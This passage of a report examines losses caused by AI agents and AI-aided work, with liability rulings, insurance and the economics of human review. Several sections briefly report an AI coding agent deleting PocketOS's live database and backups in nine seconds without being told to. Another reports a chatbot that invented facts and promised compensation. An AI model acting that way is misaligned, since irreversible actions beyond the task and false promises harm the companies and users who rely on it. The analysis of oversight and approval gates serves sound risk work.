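A 90-day "code safety reset" followed for about 335 systems that directly affect shoppers, according to several outlets citing internal documents. NDTV reports that engineers had to get two reviews and document each change before releasing it, and Canadian Occupational Safety adds that the changes had to pass automated reliability checks. As reported, these requirements depended on how important the system was, regardless of whether AI had helped with the change.

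Reviewing every change to a critical system takes more work than reviewing only AI-assisted changes, but it's probably the more practical rule. The narrower rule works only if engineers disclose the assistance, and an engineer who read bad advice from an AI and then typed the change by hand might not think of it as assisted. Amazon's 90 days of extra reviews would have ended around June 2026. The company doesn't appear to have published any results, so outsiders can't tell whether the reviews prevented outages.

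### Reports with invented sources and wrong totals

The consulting firm Deloitte has given governments several reports containing errors that its clients or critics link to AI. The AI systems seem to have been research and writing tools, not agents. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) covers the first two reports below, and *Western Australia seeks refund from Deloitte over flawed AI-aided report* (Stanciuc, 2026) covers the third. Details of the Wellington report and the size of the Australian refund are less certain because they come from a small news site's article, *Wellington Council's $435K Deloitte Report Had AI Writing* (Cross, 2026).

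| Client | Fee | Errors found after delivery | Refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian federal government | A$440,000 | Papers that don't exist, an invented quotation from a court judgment | Partial, reportedly about A$97,000 |
| Newfoundland and Labrador | Nearly C$1.6 million | Papers that don't exist, real researchers named as authors of them | None announced by November 2025 |
| Western Australia | A$166,000 | Sources that don't exist, a A$659 million total given as A$399 million | Government is seeking one |
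| Wellington City Council | NZ$435,000 | Staff counted wrongly, costs overstated by at least NZ$21.5 million | None offered |

Deloitte delivered each report with errors that the client then missed. Outsiders caught many of them. A researcher noticed the false references in the Australian federal report, and journalists at a local news outlet found those in Newfoundland. In Western Australia, a Reddit user raised concerns about the references, and Guardian Australia later found the wrong totals. Someone who knew little about welfare policy or university mergers could easily have caught these errors by looking up each reference or adding two numbers together.

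Governments lost some staff time and part of the value of the reports they had paid for. The reported federal refund comes to 22% of the fee. Deloitte also corrected the federal report and promised to correct the Newfoundland and Western Australian ones.

A larger loss would require someone to have made a decision because of an error, and there's no good evidence of that in any of the four cases. Deloitte maintained that the errors in the federal report, which concerned the enforcement of welfare rules, didn't affect its findings or recommendations. This may be correct if other sources support the same points, but it's an awkward defence because the client may wonder what a finding was based on if it stays the same after its evidence is removed. Deloitte said much the same about the Newfoundland report, where the defence is weaker because, as Paoli reports, the authors had used invented papers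 to draw conclusions about cost-effectiveness.

In Western Australia, Deloitte's report analysed the costs and benefits of merging three universities. Its cost total was A$260 million too low, which makes a merger look better than it is. The government says it was told that the errors don't change the modelling or the findings. That would make sense if the model used the individual costs and only the printed total was wrong. It's unclear whether AI contributed to the wrong total. Deloitte disclosed that it had used AI to gather research, summarise information and proofread, but people also make addition errors without AI.

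Wellington's case is different because the errors affected the main finding. Deloitte claimed that the council had 330 more staff than it needed, but it had counted vacant posts as well as filled ones. It also priced every employee at a full-time salary. If the council had dismissed people on this basis, the harm would have far exceeded the fee. Cross doesn't say that it did, and Deloitte warned in the report's fine print against relying on its assumptions for decisions. The city's mayor says AI wrote "large chunks" of the text. It isn't known whether AI also made the counting mistakes, and Deloitte hasn't publicly addressed them.

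### What turns one error into a large loss

An agent may repeat one mistake across every case it handles. Suppose the airline's refund agent misreads a fare rule and overpays 3% of customers by $200 each. At 1,000 refunds a day, the airline loses $6,000 a day. A clerk who misread the same rule but handled 40 refunds a day would cost it $240. If the airline discovers the agent's mistake after a day, it has lost $6,000, but if it waits for a quarterly audit, it has lost about $540,000. For a repeated error,

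loss = cases per day × share affected × cost per case × days until discovery − whatever the company recovers.

A faster system can repeat an error more times before anyone discovers it, and a longer delay before discovery multiplies the total harm. An error can also be repeated because many people depend on a single system, a reach that engineers call the blast radius. One faulty change at Amazon showed the wrong delivery times to shoppers in many countries, and one deleted database left many rental firms without records.

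PocketOS doesn't fit the formula well, because its agent made a single mistake and the company noticed quickly. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes. But the deletion took only nine seconds, too little time for anyone to intervene, and PocketOS couldn't reverse it by itself. When an action is irreversible, discovering it early helps much less. The offsite copies saved PocketOS from a far greater loss, and would have done so whatever the agent's reasons were.

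The danger with the Deloitte reports was that people could rely on them before the errors were found. Newfoundland published its report in May 2025 and the errors became known in November, so anyone who used it in those six months had no warning. As far as anyone knows, the losses were still modest, because governments can correct a report and nobody seems to have done anything irreversible based on the false parts.

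A company can change some of these factors without improving its agent or its evaluator. Abdelwahab states the principle as "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast". For example, the airline could limit the total value of refunds each day, or hold unusually large ones for a few hours.

### Why no reliable loss rate exists

A handful of cases can't show how often such losses happen. The most direct survey evidence comes from VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026), for which 157 people at organisations with at least 100 employees were surveyed in June 2026. Half said that in the past year their organisation had released an agent or other language-model feature that passed internal evaluations and then caused a failure customers could see. A quarter said this had happened more than once.

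According to VentureBeat, another 36% reported no such failure, 8% ran no evaluations before release, and 6% didn't track causes well enough to know. So about 54% of the organisations that ran evaluations had a failure. In August, 61% of respondents in this group reported one, according to *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026). With only 140 respondents in August, chance could easily explain the difference. Respondents chose to take part, and people whose agents had failed may have been either more or less willing than others to answer.

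Respondents in August were also more cautious about acting on automated evaluations than those in July. Among organisations with autonomous agents, the share that let some changes go live on automated evaluation alone, or planned to within a year, fell from 75% to 56%. Different people answered in the two months, and the August group contained more senior buyers. But Plumb reports a similar fall among senior buyers alone, from 88% to 61%. The survey doesn't show why the shares fell.

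The survey asked only whether at least one failure had occurred, so none of these percentages is a loss rate, which would divide the losses by the number of outputs that organisations acted on. If each task has a chance p of causing a failure, independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure in n tasks is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A company with a 50% chance of a failure in a year could be running 100 tasks with a failure rate of about 1 in 145, or a million tasks with a rate of about 1 in 1.4 million. In either case, it would be equally likely to report a failure. A wrong answer to one customer also counted the same as a six-hour outage.

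Organisations also miss many of their own failures. In the June survey, 51% monitored only how their agents were running, such as their speed, cost and error messages. Only 23% automatically checked in real time whether the answers were right. In another survey, 56% of IT professionals couldn't measure the quality of their agents' output (Pogorelec, 2026, *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations*).

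Better monitoring may make an organisation's record look worse. *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents* reports a survey of 2,527 senior decision-makers by Sinch, which sells communications software. It found that 74% of their companies had withdrawn a customer-facing agent after launch. The figure was 81% among companies with the most mature governance. Those companies may notice more problems or be readier to act on them, but they may also run more agents.

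Public incident records depend heavily on what the news reports and when. The PocketOS entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), is labelled "AI generated" and lists "significant data loss". Railway had already recovered the data, or was about to, when the entry appeared. Anyone adding up losses from such entries would count a weekend's disruption as a permanent loss, and would miss every faulty report that a company did not disclose.

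People and ordinary software also delete databases, take down websites and add up columns wrongly, so even a complete count of losses involving AI would not show whether agents make such losses more common. That is what matters most to a company deciding whether to use an agent. To find out, researchers would need to compare agents' failures per task with those of people doing the same work with the same permissions.

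## Who pays when an agent's output was wrong?

A company that gives its customers an AI system to use is usually liable for what the system tells them. The company can recover little from the model's supplier, and its insurance may not cover the loss. But only a few courts have ruled on the question so far, and the rulings below concern false statements by AI systems, not agents that moved money or deleted data.

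### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known ruling is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024). British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, ordered the airline to pay a passenger C$812.02.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website the same day to book a flight to Toronto. The site's chatbot wrote that passengers who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" linked to a page with the opposite rule, that the airline didn't accept applications after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets both ways and applied for the reduction within a week. Air Canada refused, and one of its representatives later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed out the link to that page.

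Rivers treated the claim as one of negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that its statement was wrong or misleading, that it made the statement carelessly, that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement, and that this reliance caused a loss.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, without explaining why. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called it "a remarkable submission". That wording is Rivers's, though people often attribute the separate-entity theory to the airline. The tribunal considered a chatbot part of a company's website, and the company responsible for everything there. Rivers also saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the site against another.

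The ruling leaves two questions open. Air Canada said its contract terms protected it but never produced them, so Rivers didn't decide whether a well-drafted term would have worked. The airline also gave no information about the nature of its chatbot. Rivers concluded that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care but didn't indicate how much testing would have been enough.

Of the C$812.02, C$650.88 was damages and the rest was interest and tribunal fees. The damages are C$20 too low because the decision contains two addition errors. The full-price tickets cost C$1,640.36 together, as Moffatt had said, but Rivers mistakenly corrected the total to C$1,630.36. The first reduced fare comes to C$464.23, not C$474.23.

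A small-claims decision doesn't bind other courts, and National's *What does the Air Canada's chatbot case tell us about AI liability?* predicted that the rules on AI and corporate liability probably wouldn't come from small claims court. But the principle that a company can't avoid liability by automating an action is older than chatbots. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a commentary on the case, the lawyer Sookman (2024) agrees with this principle and cites an American case in which a court held the insurer State Farm to a policy renewal that its computer had issued.

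### Rulings in Germany and China

In May 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm also held Aesthetify, a German provider of Botox and other beauty treatments, responsible after its website chatbot wrongly presented its doctors as specialists. According to Härting's *A chatbot gone astray*, the court treated the chatbot's answers as the company's own conduct, so a misleading answer breaches competition law just as a misleading advertisement would. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) reports that the court rejected the defence that the chatbot was a third party.

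No patient received any money. A consumer association had brought the case to make the company stop. The ruling wasn't final in June, when CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) noted that the company could appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

The Regional Court of Munich has also issued a temporary injunction against Google, whose AI-written search summaries had made false claims about two publishers (Techdirt, *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims*). Google argued that users could check the summaries. The court rejected this and called the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities" (Schneier and Sanders, 2026, *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*). The argument was even weaker here than in Air Canada's case, because Moffatt could have followed the link, while a publisher can't make strangers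 check what they read about it.

In January 2026 a Chinese court dismissed a user's claim against the developer of an AI system that had given him false information. The user, a man surnamed Liang, had asked the system about a university in June 2025, and it invented a campus. When he objected, it offered to compensate him if it was wrong and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for nearly 10,000 yuan. Sixth Tone reports that the court held that an AI system has no legal personality and can't make a binding promise, and that the developer hadn't authorised it to make one on the company's behalf. Neither side appealed, so the judgment is final, according to Gowling WLG's *Hangzhou AI hallucination case*.

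Rivers and the Hangzhou court both refused to treat the AI system as a legal person, but Moffatt won and Liang lost, mainly, it seems, because of what each could prove. The Hangzhou court also held that AI-generated content is a service, not a product, so a claimant has to show fault and actual damage, according to CADE Project's *Chinese court rules AI developer not automatically liable for hallucination errors*. Moffatt had to show much the same, and his evidence included two tickets and a contradictory web page. Liang had caught the error himself, which made it hard to argue that he had relied on it.

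The cases also differ in who ran the system. Air Canada's chatbot described the airline's own fares, which Air Canada could easily have checked, whereas the developer of a general-purpose system can't check every answer about every university.

American customers might also be able to invoke apparent authority, a doctrine that binds a company to its representative's promise if the company's own actions led the customer to rely on that person. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* argues that a chatbot with the company's branding and an official customer-service role gives the impression of such authority. If courts agree, a company might have to honour a discount its chatbot invented even if it had been careful, whereas liability in *Moffatt* depended on carelessness.

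### The US Federal Trade Commission's position

Andrew Ferguson chairs the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that at a Reuters event on September 25, 2026, he promised to resist "this anthropomorphizing of these tools" for as long as he is chairman. He compared agents to ordinary tools, which people don't treat as the problem when they carry out an instruction. He added that when AI companies had blamed a system for escaping human control, its records later showed that it had followed instructions.

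Ferguson's description doesn't fit every incident. Nobody told the agent at PocketOS to delete the live database. Brinsa answers that the agent never exceeded the access people had given it. That seems right, but refusing to blame the agent doesn't settle how the three companies involved should divide the loss. PocketOS created the access token, Railway designed a system in which one token could delete everything, and Anthropic built the model that used the token.

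Ferguson has taken a narrow view of suppliers' liability. In 2024, as a commissioner, he opposed an FTC case against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. He argued that a supplier isn't liable merely because customers could misuse its product, and the FTC set aside its order against Rytr in December 2025. But Zweifel-Keegan writes in *A view from DC* that the FTC under Ferguson has opened an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, which reportedly covers their controls on agents.

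The chairman's remarks aren't law, and the FTC's closest written position is a proposed policy statement. According to the FTC's announcement, the statement is mainly about AI companies that distort outputs for undisclosed ideological ends. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) writes that, under the proposal, a wrong output doesn't in itself break the law, but a company may deceive consumers if it misrepresents how likely wrong outputs are.

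A company that advertises its agent as 99% accurate needs a sound measurement behind the figure. An AI judge that accepts half of all failed work doesn't provide one. In August, Forkast reported that federal regulators had not yet applied their new AI policies to the behaviour of agents in use. A draft bill, the AI AGENT Act, would make the FTC the main authority for consumer agents, but Congress hadn't passed it.

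### What the company can recover from its supplier

An airline that has compensated its customers might try to recover the money from the company that supplied the model, but the standard contracts give it little basis for a claim. OpenAI's services agreement and Anthropic's commercial terms, as they stood in 2025, don't guarantee that outputs are accurate. They require the business customer to judge whether an output suits its purpose, with human review where appropriate. Both suppliers do offer to defend customers against certain copyright claims over outputs, but that protection doesn't cover wrong answers.

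Both contracts also exclude lost profits and other indirect losses, and they generally cap the remaining liability at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. The airline's agent overpaid refunds by $540,000 before a quarterly audit found the mistake. Without a promise of accuracy, the airline would probably lose a claim against its supplier. Even if it won, it would bear at least $440,000 of the loss if it had paid the supplier $100,000 over the past year.

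Suppliers have a reasonable case for these terms. They don't know whether a customer will use a model to draft birthday cards or to move millions of dollars, and they don't set the agent's permissions. A supplier that accepted unlimited liability would have to charge low-risk customers for the risks of others. But only the supplier can correct a fault in the model itself, and a liability cap based on fees gives it little financial reason to do so beyond keeping customers. Large customers may be able to negotiate better terms.

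### The EU's new product liability rules

Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, no contract can limit what a supplier owes an injured person. The directive applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026. It expressly includes software, whether on a device or in the cloud, and its preamble mentions AI systems. Lawyers had long disagreed about whether the 1985 directive covered software.

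An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence. If the technology's complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove the defect or that it caused the damage, a court can presume either one, provided the claimant shows that it is likely. Manufacturers remain responsible for defects that arise from later software updates under their control.

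The directive would have helped hardly anyone in the cases described so far. It provides compensation only to individuals, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and loss of data. It excludes purely financial loss, property used only for work, and data used for professional purposes.

| Loss | Would the new directive cover it? |
|---|---|
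| Moffatt's extra airfare | No, it was purely financial |
| PocketOS's deleted database | No, the claimant is a company and the data were professional |
| A government's fee for a faulty report | No, for the same reason as the airfare, and a government isn't an individual |
| Family photos deleted by a faulty home agent | Probably, if the owner can show a defect |
| An injury caused by a faulty agent controlling a machine | Probably, if the injured person can show a defect |

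The defect may also be hard to identify. The preamble excludes information from the definition of a product, so the publisher of an e-book isn't liable under the directive for wrong advice in it. If an AI system gives someone dangerous medical advice, a court will have to decide whether the person received bad information or used defective software.

### Insurers

A company's liability insurance may not cover losses from AI, because some insurers want to exclude them. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies with such exclusions. AIG told the newspaper that it had no plans at that point to use its exclusion. Berkley's wording was the broadest, covering claims that involved "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under that wording, a company that used AI to proofread a contract could have to argue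 over whether a claim about the contract involved AI.

Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, has offered optional exclusions for general liability policies since January 2026. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (which includes defamation) arising from generative AI. Verisk defines generative AI as a system that is trained on data and can create content such as text, images or code, which would include most of the agents discussed here.

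General liability policies wouldn't normally have covered Moffatt's fare anyway, because there was no injury or damage. Claims over bad advice or faulty services usually fall under professional liability cover, known in the US as errors and omissions insurance. Berkley intended its exclusion partly for those policies, so it matters more than Verisk's wording to a company with a refund agent.

Some insurers sell cover specifically for AI errors. In May 2025, the Financial Times described a policy from insurers at Lloyd's of London, developed by the start-up Armilla, that covers claims from customers harmed by an underperforming AI tool. Armilla first assesses how well the tool performs. The policy pays only if performance later falls below that level, for example from 95% correct answers to 85%, so a single wrong answer like Air Canada's wouldn't be enough.

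Such a policy depends on the quality of the evaluator. If the evaluator has a J of 0.7, a real fall in performance from 95% to 85% appears as a fall of only 7 points. If the evaluator also accepts more bad work than it used to, the fall may not appear at all, and the company could struggle to prove its claim.

### When a customer's own agent buys the wrong thing

The cases so far involve a company's AI system, but people can also let an agent shop for them. Suppose a customer asks an agent for running shoes in size 10, and it orders size 12. The shop delivered what the agent ordered, so the shop has done nothing wrong.

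American law limits a credit-card holder's liability for unauthorised use to $50, and cardholders can dispute a charge for goods that never arrived or weren't what the shop agreed to deliver. Neither rule clearly helps a customer whose agent ordered the wrong shoes. The shoes match the order, and use of a card is unauthorised only if the person using it had no actual, implied or apparent authority. A customer who gave an agent the card and told it to buy shoes has probably given it that authority, at least as far as the shop can tell.

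Similarly, if a consumer gives someone else the means of access to a debit card account, that person's payments generally count as authorised until the consumer tells the bank otherwise. Both rules refer to a "person", and lawmakers wrote them before software could choose a purchase. A court could decide that the agent is the customer's tool, in which case the customer made the payment. Bramwell (2026), in *Can You Get Your Money Back*, therefore calls the legal protections "murky".

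For now, the customer's best protection may be the ordinary right to return purchases. In the EU, consumers can cancel most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason, so it doesn't matter whether the customer or the agent chose the wrong item. That right doesn't cover plane tickets or hotel rooms for fixed dates, where a mistaken booking can cost far more than a pair of shoes in the wrong size.

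### What the rules reward

A company that must pay for its agent's mistakes has a reason to look for them, but few of the people who lose money claim it back. Moffatt spent 15 months pursuing a few hundred dollars. Suppose a chatbot gives the same wrong answer to 1,000 customers and each loses $650, for a total of $650,000. If one in 20 claims successfully, the company pays $32,500, so it would lose money by spending $100,000 on a check that prevented all the harm.

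A company's incentive to check for errors also depends on the legal standard. If it is liable only when it has been careless, good testing both prevents errors and provides a defence when one gets through. The defence also gives it a reason to prefer checks that look thorough. Under liability without fault, as in the EU directive, testing provides no such defence, so only checks that actually prevent harm are worth paying for. A supplier protected by a cap, or a consultancy that refunds a fifth of its fee, has less reason to check than a company under either standard.

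When the airline's refund agent pays a customer too much, the airline loses money and will want to find out why, but when the agent wrongly refuses a refund, the airline keeps the money unless the customer complains. An airline that audits only the refunds it paid would never find the wrongful refusals.

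## How much checking is worth its cost, and which outputs should a person see?

An airline could have staff check every refund its agent pays or refuses, but the staff might well cost more than the mistakes. How much checking is sensible depends on how much harm each kind of error does, how often the agent is wrong, and how long a mistake takes to find.

### The expected cost of an output

A company pays for the bad work it accepts, the good work it rejects, and the check itself. As before, p is the share of work that is good, and the evaluator accepts good work at rate a and bad work at rate b. Then

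expected cost per output = (1 − p) × b × x + p × (1 − a) × y + z,

where x is the loss from a wrong acceptance, y is the cost of a wrong rejection and z is the cost of the check. Staff also have to redo the bad work that the evaluator catches, so x counts only what the company loses on top of that. The cost y is the price of redoing good work or, if nobody redoes it, the value of what the company threw away.

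Suppose the airline's agent gets 90% of refunds right, a wrong rejection costs $5 of staff time, and an AI judge costs 2 cents per run. The judge scores each run, and the airline sets the minimum score for acceptance. With a lenient threshold, the judge accepts 90% of good work and 20% of bad work. With a strict one, it accepts 75% of good work and 5% of bad work. The airline could also skip the judge and either accept everything or have staff redo everything. The table shows the cost of each policy per 1,000 refunds.

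| Policy | x = $4 | x = $20 | x = $100 | x = $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | $400 | $2,000 | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| Lenient threshold | $550 | $870 | $2,470 | $20,470 |
| Strict threshold | $1,165 | $1,245 | $1,645 | $6,145 |
| Staff redo everything | $4,500 | $4,500 | $4,500 | $4,500 |

Each policy is cheapest at one of these losses. Moving from the lenient threshold to the strict one stops 15 more bad refunds but rejects 135 more good ones, or nine for each bad one stopped. The strict threshold therefore saves money only if a wrong acceptance costs more than nine times as much as a wrong rejection, which here means more than $45. If a wrong rejection cost $15, perhaps because staff sometimes paid the customer twice, the lenient threshold would remain cheaper until a wrong acceptance cost $135.

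The same reasoning applies to a single output. If the chance that it is bad is q, accepting it costs qx on average and rejecting it costs (1 − q)y. The airline should reject it when q is above y / (x + y), which is 20% for a $20 loss, 4.8% for a $100 loss and 0.5% for a $1,000 loss. To use this rule, the airline needs scores that correspond to real probabilities, but a judge's stated confidence often doesn't. The last row of the table also looks better than it should, because the table assumes that staff never make mistakes.

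### How long a check should last

The formula assumes a check takes a fixed amount of effort, but a person can spend one minute on a draft or an hour. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) works out how long is worth spending, measuring everything in minutes. A worker receives a draft from an AI system, and the draft contains a mistake with probability q. Finding the mistake takes k minutes on average, and the chance of having found it after t minutes is 1 − e^(−t/k). Repairing it takes r minutes. A missed mistake takes up c minutes of somebody's time later.

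Suppose k is 5, r is 10 and c is 600, so an escaped mistake takes ten hours to put right. If 10% of drafts contain a mistake, the first minute of checking finds one in about 1.8% of drafts. Each find saves 590 minutes, so that first minute saves nearly 11 minutes on average. Later minutes save less, because the worker has probably already found any mistake that was there. After about 12 minutes, another minute of checking saves less than a minute, and the worker should stop. In general,

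best checking time = k × ln(q / q₀), where q₀ = k / (c − r).

Here q₀ is 5/590, or about 0.85%. If the agent's error rate is lower than that, even the first minute of checking costs more than it saves, so the worker shouldn't check at all.

| Agent's error rate | Best checking time | Mistakes that escape per 1,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 8.5 |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 8.5 |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 8.5 |
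| 0.5% | None | 5 |
| 0.1% | None | 1 |

Surprisingly, the last column shows that a better agent saves the worker time but lets just as many mistakes through until its error rate falls below 0.85%. The worker stops checking when the remaining chance of a mistake is too small to justify another minute, and that threshold is the same for every agent. With a better agent, the worker starts closer to the threshold, so they reach it sooner.

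When mistakes are easier to find, a worker can spend less time checking and still miss fewer of them. If links to the evidence halved the average search time to 2.5 minutes, the worker would check a draft from the 10% agent for about 8 minutes instead of 12, and would miss only about 4 mistakes per 1,000 drafts.

These results assume that a draft contains at most one mistake that matters, that repairs always work, and that the worker knows the agent's error rate. They also assume that the worker never mistakes good work for bad, so the model leaves out the cost of wrong rejections, and that the worker checks for the whole planned time, even after finding a mistake. If the worker instead stops at the first mistake, slightly more mistakes get through when the agent is better. A mistake gets through in 0.84% of drafts when the agent's error rate is 2%, compared with 0.60% when it is 30%. With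 other patterns of search, this share can rise or fall as the agent improves. But Lijo proves that for any pattern, a worker who minimises total cost never checks longer because the agent has improved, so less checking always offsets some of the gain in quality.

The assumption about search time may be the weakest one for human reviewers. In Microsoft's third study, reviewers with about five minutes per answer caught 13 of 24 wrong answers, which would fit an average search time of a little over six minutes. The model implies that they would have caught about half of the other 11 with another five minutes, which seems optimistic for reviewers who don't know the subject well.

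### Working with the wrong error rate

A worker who trusts the agent too much looks productive. Suppose the true error rate is 10% but the worker believes it is 1%. The worker then checks each draft for less than a minute instead of 12, and the share of drafts with an escaped mistake rises from 0.85% to 8.5%. The worker appears to save about 12 minutes per draft, but the company loses about 33 minutes per draft once somebody has dealt with the extra mistakes. Overestimating the error rate by a factor of ten loses only 7 minutes per draft.

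Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5. The reviewer checked short briefs, each with nine financial figures, three for each of three companies. Some briefs contained one planted error, such as a figure from the wrong period. The reviewer could look up the companies' accounts one line at a time. Its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 600 minutes.

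In the main comparison, 30% of 40 briefs contained an error. When the model reviewing them was told the true error rate, it let no wrong figures through. When it was told the rate was 3%, it made no lookups on 29 of the briefs and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of all 40. Adding a warning to treat the 3% as unverified hardly helped, and 17.5% of briefs still went out with a wrong figure. In 26 of these 40 reviews, the model called the 3% rate unverified and then checked nothing.

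The harm came from the false error rate in the reviewer's instructions, not from careless reading. The reviewer corrected every error that its lookups exposed. Skipping the check was also reasonable given what it was told, because nine lookups would have taken 27 minutes, while a 3% chance of losing 600 minutes is an expected loss of only 18 minutes. The model predicts that checking time rises gradually with the error rate, but the reviewer nearly always checked either every line or none.

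The experiment covers one AI model and one kind of task, with planted errors, and provides no direct evidence about people. Still, it gives companies that use an AI reviewer good reason to be careful about including any error rate in the reviewer's instructions. A rate measured on last year's agent, or copied from a supplier's brochure, could lead the reviewer to stop checking.

Checking can also be a waste. Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model, made no mistakes of its own in 140 briefs. When Sonnet reviewed 20 of them, it checked every line and corrected nothing. Having Haiku write the briefs and Sonnet review them cost 2.2 times as much as having Sonnet write them alone, and took 3.2 times as long.

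### The break-even price of a defect

Many companies don't know what an escaped defect costs them. Lijo suggests calculating how expensive a defect would have to be before the AI system stopped being worthwhile:

break-even cost = minutes saved per task / extra escaped defects per task.

If an agent saves 18 minutes per task but lets through 3 extra defects per 100 tasks, it saves time overall only if each extra defect takes less than 18 / 0.03 = 600 minutes (10 hours) of work on average. A company should therefore use the agent if its defects take an hour to fix, but not if each one takes up a week of work.

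Lijo applied this to the business case that GPT-4 got wrong in the Boston Consulting Group experiment. The two groups with AI saved 11.5 and 6.8 minutes, but were wrong 24.5 and 13.9 percentage points more often. In both groups, the time saved would outweigh the added errors only if undoing a wrong answer took less than about 48 minutes, and few clients could undo a bad business decision that quickly.

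### How review limits the savings

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) measured how much time an AI model saves once an expert's review is counted. The 220 tasks came from 44 occupations and included producing legal documents, sales forecasts and engineering designs. A professional needed 404 minutes per task on average, and an expert needed 109 minutes to assess a model's version. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes, and experts preferred its version to the professional's 39% of the time.

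Suppose an expert tries the model once, reviews the result and does the task by hand if the result isn't good enough. The expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, which makes the expert 1.12 times as fast as working without AI. If the expert keeps trying the model until the result is good enough, the speed-up is 1.39 times. With GPT-4o, a weaker model, trying once slowed the work to 0.87 times the unaided speed. OpenAI's announcement said that models could complete these tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts, but that figure leaves out the review.

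These measurements date from October 2025, and models have improved a lot since then. If a model's work were good enough 90% of the time, the formula for a single try would give a speed-up of about 2.6. Even a perfect model couldn't exceed 3.6, as Lijo points out, because the expert would still spend 109 minutes reviewing each result. For a larger speed-up, the expert would have to review faster or skip some reviews.

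The estimate may be too low, because it assumes that the expert starts again whenever the model's version isn't the better one. Other experts most often rated GPT-5's losing work "acceptable but subpar". The estimate may also be too high, because it assumes that the review catches every mistake, and it leaves out the cost of catastrophic ones. Experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's failures catastrophic, a category that includes wrong diagnoses and recommendations to commit fraud.

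In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) argues that the share of work people must still review limits the use of AI in regulated firms more than accuracy does. Ahuja tested four models on six kinds of financial document work in three set-ups, for a total of 72 combinations. In 57 of them, the model got at least one complete case right, and a demonstration shows little more than that. Only 32 also met a stricter standard for accuracy, consistency over repeated runs, genuine citations and informative confidence ratings.

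Ahuja then calculated how much of the output a person would have to review to keep the remaining errors below 1%, starting with the items in which the model had least confidence:

- A plain set-up that gave no confidence ratings required review of 100% of the output.
- A set-up that cited its sources and rated its confidence required review of 49%, and kept errors within the limit in 17 of 20 cases.
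- A set-up that also checked its own work required review of 44% and took 2.3 times as long as the plain one. It kept errors within the limit in 16 of 20 cases.

The difference between 17 and 16 cases is too small to show that the self-check made the results less safe. More importantly, the limit failed in some cases under both set-ups that let people skip work, so a company can't assume that a confidence cut-off chosen in a pilot will hold.

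The 100% figure follows from how Ahuja defines the problem. Without confidence ratings, the method cannot rank the items, so a person must review them all. But a firm can also sort work by type. Every set-up extracted fixed fields from fund documents without error, so a firm could reasonably review little of that work and concentrate on checking account reconciliations, where accuracy averaged only 80%. Ahuja warns that the study is small, that one practitioner's judgement set the standard, and that most documents were artificial and cleaner than real ones.

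### Which outputs go to a person

Reviewing 1,000 refunds a day at five minutes each would take 83 hours of staff time. If the airline held only the 30 largest for review, the work would take two and a half hours. Organisations use several criteria to choose which outputs a person sees.

One factor in deciding whether a person should review an action is whether it can be undone, because an irreversible action needs approval beforehand. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes an approval gate that sorts an agent's actions by how reversible they are and how much damage a mistake could do. Rules block the most dangerous actions and allow low-risk ones automatically, while everything else waits for a person's approval.

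The likely loss from an error also matters in deciding which outputs a person should see. Meta's RADAR system lets some low-risk code changes go live without human review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) explains that automated changes go through safety checks, a risk score and an AI reviewer, and that a failure at any stage sends the change to a person. By default, a change written by an employee can skip human review only if its risk score is among the lowest 5%. Some code never qualifies, including code covered by US rules on financial reporting.

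Confidence helps to sort the cases in between, provided that low confidence really does predict errors. In Ahuja's tests on summaries of real company filings, it was barely better than chance. An airline might combine the three criteria like this:

| Agent's action | Route |
|---|---|
| Looks up a booking | No approval |
| Pays a small refund that matches the airline's records | Automatic check, then payment |
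| Pays a small refund, but the judge has low confidence | An employee reviews it before payment |
| Pays a large refund | An employee reviews it before payment, whatever the judge's confidence |
| Deletes customer records | Blocked |

These boundaries can change as evidence accumulates. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) recommends widening an agent's authority one class of action at a time and always requiring human approval for some actions. A good record with small refunds is weak evidence of how the agent will handle bank details.

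### Releasing answers with a guarantee

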